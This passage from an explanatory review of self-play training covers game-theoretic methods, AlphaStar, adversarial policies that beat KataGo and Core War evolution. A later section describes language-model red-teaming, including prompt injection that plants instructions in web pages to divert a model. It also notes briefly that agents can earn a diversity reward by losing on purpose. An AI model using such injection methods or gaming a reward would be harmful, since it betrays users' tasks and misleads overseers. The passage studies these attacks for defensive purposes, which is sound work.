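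The researchers gave each method the same amount of training and compared the resulting populations. Rectified Nash response beat the other methods in both games across a wide range of training budgets. Nash response did about as well as training against an equal mixture of all earlier agents, a method similar to the Hall of Fame, and self-play did worst.

However, the main comparison counted only self-play's final agent, while the other methods could use their whole populations. A single agent is at a severe disadvantage in a game where every strategy has a counter. When the researchers kept all of self-play's agents, it still came last in Lotto, but by less, and in Blotto it slightly beat both Nash response and the equal-mixture method. So self-play had found useful agents, at least in Blotto, and much of its poor result there came from leaving out all but the last one.

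### Does rectified Nash response find the equilibrium?

McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) prove in *Pipeline PSRO* that rectified Nash response can stop too early. They add a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others by 2/5, so always playing it is the equilibrium. Starting from rock, rectified Nash response adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium of these three is an equal mixture. Each strategy then trains only against the opponents it beats or ties with, so rock faces an even mix of rock and scissors. Rock scores 1/2 against this mix and the fourth strategy scores 2/5, so training finds nothing new. The same happens to paper and scissors, and the algorithm stops. Ordinary Nash response would train against the equal mixture of all three and find the fourth strategy immediately.

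The counterexample follows Balduzzi and colleagues' verbal description. Their pseudocode differs slightly in that it rewards a new agent for its wins against the equilibrium mixture and ignores its losses. Under that rule, rock, paper and scissors each score 1/3 and the fourth strategy scores 2/5, so the algorithm would find it. But if the fourth strategy wins by only 3/10, this version also gets stuck.

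In McAleer and colleagues' experiments, rectified Nash response rarely came close to equilibrium in random games with 60 strategies and remained easy to exploit in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) reports that the method stopped too early in Kuhn poker, a simpler game, and surprisingly did not make the population more diverse. However, Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method for symmetric games, and poker is not symmetric because the two players act in turn and so have different roles.

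The same restriction rules out a direct application to predators and prey, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. One way around it is to train a single agent to play both roles, as McAleer and colleagues did for Leduc poker. A predator and a prey could also compete as a pair against other pairs, but we couldn't tell from the pair's score which of the two had improved.

In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) question the goal of enlarging the gamescape. They prove that a population with a larger gamescape may be no closer to equilibrium, and that a population can get closer without enlarging its gamescape. For example, if a population already contains rock, paper and scissors, adding a player who always forfeits produces a new kind of result but no better way to play. Nash response avoids this mistake because it only adds agents that beat the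 current equilibrium. The objection is more serious for methods that reward new agents for unusual results, since an agent can earn that reward by losing on purpose.

Yao and colleagues also compared four methods on Goofspiel, a bidding card game in which every fixed strategy has a simple counter. The final agents from rectified Nash response won only 39% of games against those from ordinary Nash response, and also lost to those from the other two methods. The method's success in Blotto and Lotto evidently doesn't extend to every game with many cycles.

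### Where the cycles are in real games

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the upper end because few strategies are excellent, and narrow at the lower end because few lose to everything. Most cycles are in the wide middle.

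The researchers measure this shape by finding a game's Nash equilibrium, putting the strategies it uses into one cluster, then removing them and repeating the process with the rest. In McAleer and colleagues' four-strategy game, the winning strategy forms a cluster of its own, and rock, paper and scissors form the next. Czarnecki and colleagues applied this method to about 1,000 players per game, mostly search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. In games such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on tiny boards, the largest clusters were among players of middling skill.

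They also prove that games with many moves contain enormous cycles. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategies they are following, then play out the result that a shared table assigns to that pair. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in Go. Sensible players wouldn't use these strategies, so the proof shows that such long cycles exist but not how often they arise in real play.

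Czarnecki and colleagues also found the spinning-top shape in about 900 agents from AlphaStar, a StarCraft II system, but this is weaker evidence. Those agents came from league training, in which new agents learn to beat older ones, so the earliest resemble agents designed to lose. The researchers acknowledge that the shape may reflect the training more than the game.

Games between humans provide a more independent check. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) drew on a collection of over a billion online games and found that cycles were most common at middling ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). Sanjaya and colleagues infer that cycles make it harder to improve, because most chess players are rated between 1300 and 1700, where cycles peak. They may be right, but players could also get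 stuck there for many other reasons.

If the spinning-top picture is right, the number of opponents an agent needs depends on its skill. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population includes a whole cluster, any new agent that beats every member of the population must belong to a better cluster. If a cluster has only one member, beating that member is enough. In the wide middle, an agent may have to beat hundreds of different opponents before we can be sure it has improved. Agents that start out strong, perhaps by imitating human experts or searching ahead, may skip much of the middle and need fewer opponents.

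Czarnecki and colleagues tested when beating current opponents leads to overall improvement by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest strategy that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but populations above a certain size, which varied between games, nearly always reached the best strategies. A population of one was enough in a game that followed Elo ratings exactly, while no population size they tried prevented cycling in the disc game.

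Blotto doesn't fit this pattern either, because its clusters keep growing as skill increases. A good Blotto player has to be unpredictable about which areas get the most coins, so stronger play requires mixing more strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash response on Blotto, where cycles remain a problem even among the best players, so its advantage there may not carry over to games like chess and Go.

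## What do these results imply for self-play training?

DeepMind designed AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, with cycles in mind. StarCraft players build an economy and an army in real time, and an army that beats one opponent often loses to a different kind. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that plain self-play learns quickly but may chase such cycles indefinitely. They therefore trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies, which brought the league to almost 900 players. The 12 agents had three roles:

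- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones meant to become strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and the exploiter started again from its original state.
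- Six league exploiters trained against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

A Hall of Fame that picks past champions at random wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar's main agents instead met past players with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

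Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version with one map and one race. They rated each agent against a set of test opponents, and also recorded its win rate against whichever of its own past versions gave it the most trouble, averaged over training:

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past selves |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
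| Past players, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

The last two ratings are so close that we would expect a nearly even match. But the agent trained by self-play alone typically had a past version that beat it more often than not, and its rating does not show this.

Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. This comparison probably somewhat overstates the full league's advantage, because 40 of the test opponents came from an earlier stage of full league training. A better sign is that the main agents kept improving against held-out agents, which the researchers had trained separately to follow 17 particular strategies.

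The league also depended heavily on human data, without which the rating was only 149. Every agent began by imitating human games, which raised the rating to 1,020. Penalising agents for drifting away from human play and rewarding them for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. So AlphaStar doesn't show that a league can find all the important strategies by itself.

AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official server. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them and prepare a strategy against them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

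### The weak player that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that programs trained solely to beat KataGo succeeded. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human professional. Go had seemed a safer game for self-play because Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model implies that cycles matter little among excellent players.

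Researchers froze the Go program KataGo and trained an adversary, starting from random play, against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, but could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It played an early version of KataGo first, then stronger ones. This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so they trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule in place.

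This adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it superhuman. With ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

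An amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. If each wins nearly every time, the Nash equilibrium among the three plays each about a third of the time, and the spinning-top method would put KataGo in the same cluster as the amateur. Czarnecki and colleagues didn't see this in their data because the shape the method finds depends on which players are sampled, and theirs were mostly ordinary search programs, none of them trained to beat one particular opponent.

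A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Self-play had made KataGo strong against itself and against new opponents who play sensible Go, but it had not prepared KataGo for a new opponent who plays badly in an unfamiliar way.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network when it used 4,096 search steps.

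Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. They found successful attackers every time:

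| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, against a new attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% attacker used a new trick that did not involve rings, while the others all found variations on the ring.

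The nine rounds are informative because Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defender. With modest search, each defender usually beat all earlier attackers, and attackers usually beat all earlier defenders. This would look like an arms race in a CIAO plot or a Master Tournament, and in the historical sense it was one. But the new attacker, which had never met the intermediate defenders, beat the final one with less than 5% of the computation spent on that defender. The training did help when the defender searched more, since the same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps.

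The vision transformer also lost, so the old network design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore. They didn't test a league like AlphaStar's on Go, so we don't know whether exploiters would have found the ring during training.

### Digital Red Queen

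Researchers can study these questions with less computing in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called warriors, run in the same circular memory, usually 8,000 cells long. Each is written to crash the others, for example by overwriting their instructions, and the last one running wins. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors.

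A run starts with one warrior. In each round, the language model proposes changes, the simulator tests the changed warriors against earlier champions, and the best warrior becomes the next champion. The search keeps the best warrior of each type, where type depends on how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. When Kumar and colleagues kept only one warrior, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

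A battle between N warriors awards N points at a constant rate, split equally among those still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. The average score is always 1, as in Sims's contest over the cube, so the researchers needed outside opponents to measure progress. Core War has decades of programs written by people that could serve as those opponents.

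They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. For 96% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. However, the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 28% of the human warriors, which suggests most had specialised in their own training opponent.

The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. Kumar and colleagues varied the history length, which is the number of recent champions each new warrior had to fight. They tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. They defined a champion's generality as the share of these warriors that it beat or tied.

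Lengthening the history from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77%. But generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including 1, where cycles were most common. Champions can therefore improve in general while still forming cycles. Suppose three successive champions beat 40%, 45% and 50% of the human warriors, and each beats the one before it, but the first beats the third. They form a cycle even though generality rises each time. This fits Balduzzi and colleagues' result that a game can have both a transitive and a cyclic part. We therefore can't judge a training method by counting cycles alone.

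When warriors fight all previous champions, as in the Hall of Fame, each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents and so changes the task less than the one before. Kumar and colleagues found that champions' results against the human warriors changed less with each round, and they acknowledge that such an archive should produce part of this effect. A run that settles down may have found a good general strategy, or its newest opponents may carry too little weight to change the strategy further.

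Champions from separate runs also came to perform more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. A slowly changing task within each run doesn't obviously explain this convergence. Kumar and colleagues compare it to unrelated animals evolving similar eyes, but the effect is weak and appears only when they pool many runs.

One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones. It had not faced those opponents before, which makes this a much better test than a tournament within one run. But their programmers had never seen this warrior, so the test doesn't show how it would do against a program written to beat it. KataGo also did very well against unfamiliar opponents until someone trained a program to beat it.

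### Language models as attackers and defenders

Developers now use self-play to make language models safer. An attacker model tries to make a defender model misbehave, and the defender learns to resist. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to play both roles. The method cut attackers' success rates by up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. Attacks were also 18% more varied when both roles were trained together than when an attacker was trained against a fixed defender.

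Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model that scores the game. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer with a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice.

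Tests with outside attackers suggest that Liu and colleagues' self-play training leaves models far from robust. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that attacks that adapt to the model they face succeeded 34% to 62% of the time against two original models, and 16% to 41% of the time after the training. That paper proposes a competing method, so its choice of tests may not be neutral, but the remaining weakness is large.

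*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI. Its attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. During self-play, the attacker's success rate against a defender repeatedly rose and dipped. Wallace and colleagues interpret the dips as the defender learning to resist one strategy before the attacker moved to another.

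The curve would look much the same if both sides were cycling, but the researchers also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers almost always did better against every saved defender, and defenders improved fairly steadily on held-out tests. Variety mattered here too, since attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow range of strategies, while training against many defenders with different strengths made them look for each one's weakness.

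OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a scenario kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against the new model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 competition. These are good results, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, and the competitors wrote their attacks for older models. The experience with Go suggests a harder test, which is to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6.

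Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, relies more heavily on an oscillating score. Four defenders try to survive while an attacker learns which enemy units to send. Hill plots the defenders' survival time, which rises with repeated dips, and calls this pattern characteristic of an arms race. According to the caption, the curve illustrates the typical dynamic and is not raw data from a single run. Even a real curve of this shape could come from cycling, and Hill describes attackers switching between two tactics as defenders learn to counter each one. Hill's other experiments show that training both sides together changed how they played. For example, the defenders spread out in 93% of games, compared with 13% when they trained against random attacks. But the paper doesn't include a match between late defenders and early attackers.

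### When the score is not purely relative

In zero-sum self-play, the score only compares the two sides. Some language-model training is also called self-play, but it scores the model against an external check. For example, a model writes programming problems and tries to solve them, and a computer runs each solution to check it. A later model can't make a correct solution wrong, whereas in a zero-sum game a new opponent can beat a strategy that used to win.

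The success rate can still mislead. A model that solves half of its own problems in both the first week and the tenth may have learned to solve much harder problems, or it may have learned nothing. Developers can check by saving the problems from both weeks and giving them to both versions of the model. They should also include problems from elsewhere, since the model might improve only on the kind it tends to generate.

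Many systems fall between these two cases. GPT-Red's defenders earn rewards for completing their original task as well as for resisting the attack, so part of their score has a fixed meaning. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) use language models to write search algorithms that can play many different games. In each stage, the system tests these algorithms against a fixed opponent. When a champion clearly beats that opponent, the system freezes the champion and makes it the opponent for the next stage.

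Li and colleagues argue that these ever-stronger opponents force the algorithms to become more robust. Beating the latest champion doesn't guarantee robustness, as the disc game shows, but they also measured how much of the possible improvement over a fixed, standard search algorithm each new algorithm achieved. If the standard algorithm averages 0.2 against the current opponent, the new one averages 0.6 and the maximum is 1, the new one has achieved (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or half, of the possible improvement. They then tested the finished algorithms on games not used in training, using rating methods that allow for cycles. The algorithms ranked near the top among 15 established competitors, which is much stronger evidence of robustness than a series of wins over their own predecessors.

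### Checks for a training run

The check for cycling and forgetting that takes the least compute is to save checkpoints throughout training and play them all against each other. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, so 100 games per pair takes 19,000 games. With 100 games, a measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so cycles with narrow win margins may be due to chance. Each checkpoint's worst result matters as well as its average, because forgetting appears there first. If the two sides have different roles, every attacker checkpoint needs to play every defender checkpoint, including later ones.

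Held-out opponents should come from separate runs, other training methods or people. If developers use them to decide which checkpoint to keep, they are no longer held out, and the final test needs other opponents. Weak and eccentric players are also worth including. The adversary that beat KataGo loses to amateurs, so a test set of the strongest available programs would have left it out.

Finally, developers should freeze the finished agent, give it as much search as it will have in use, and train new opponents to beat it. They should report how much computation this took, since almost any agent will lose to an opponent with enough training. One failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three of the attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat those defenders. The earlier attackers had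 apparently got stuck, so it makes sense to train attackers from several starting points.

When an exploiter beats an agent, developers can test it in a few games against weaker players. If it loses to them, it has found a specific weakness in the agent. If it beats them too, it may just be a better player. After repairing a weakness, developers need to resume training the exploiter, because the old version's failure shows only that the agent can now resist that version.
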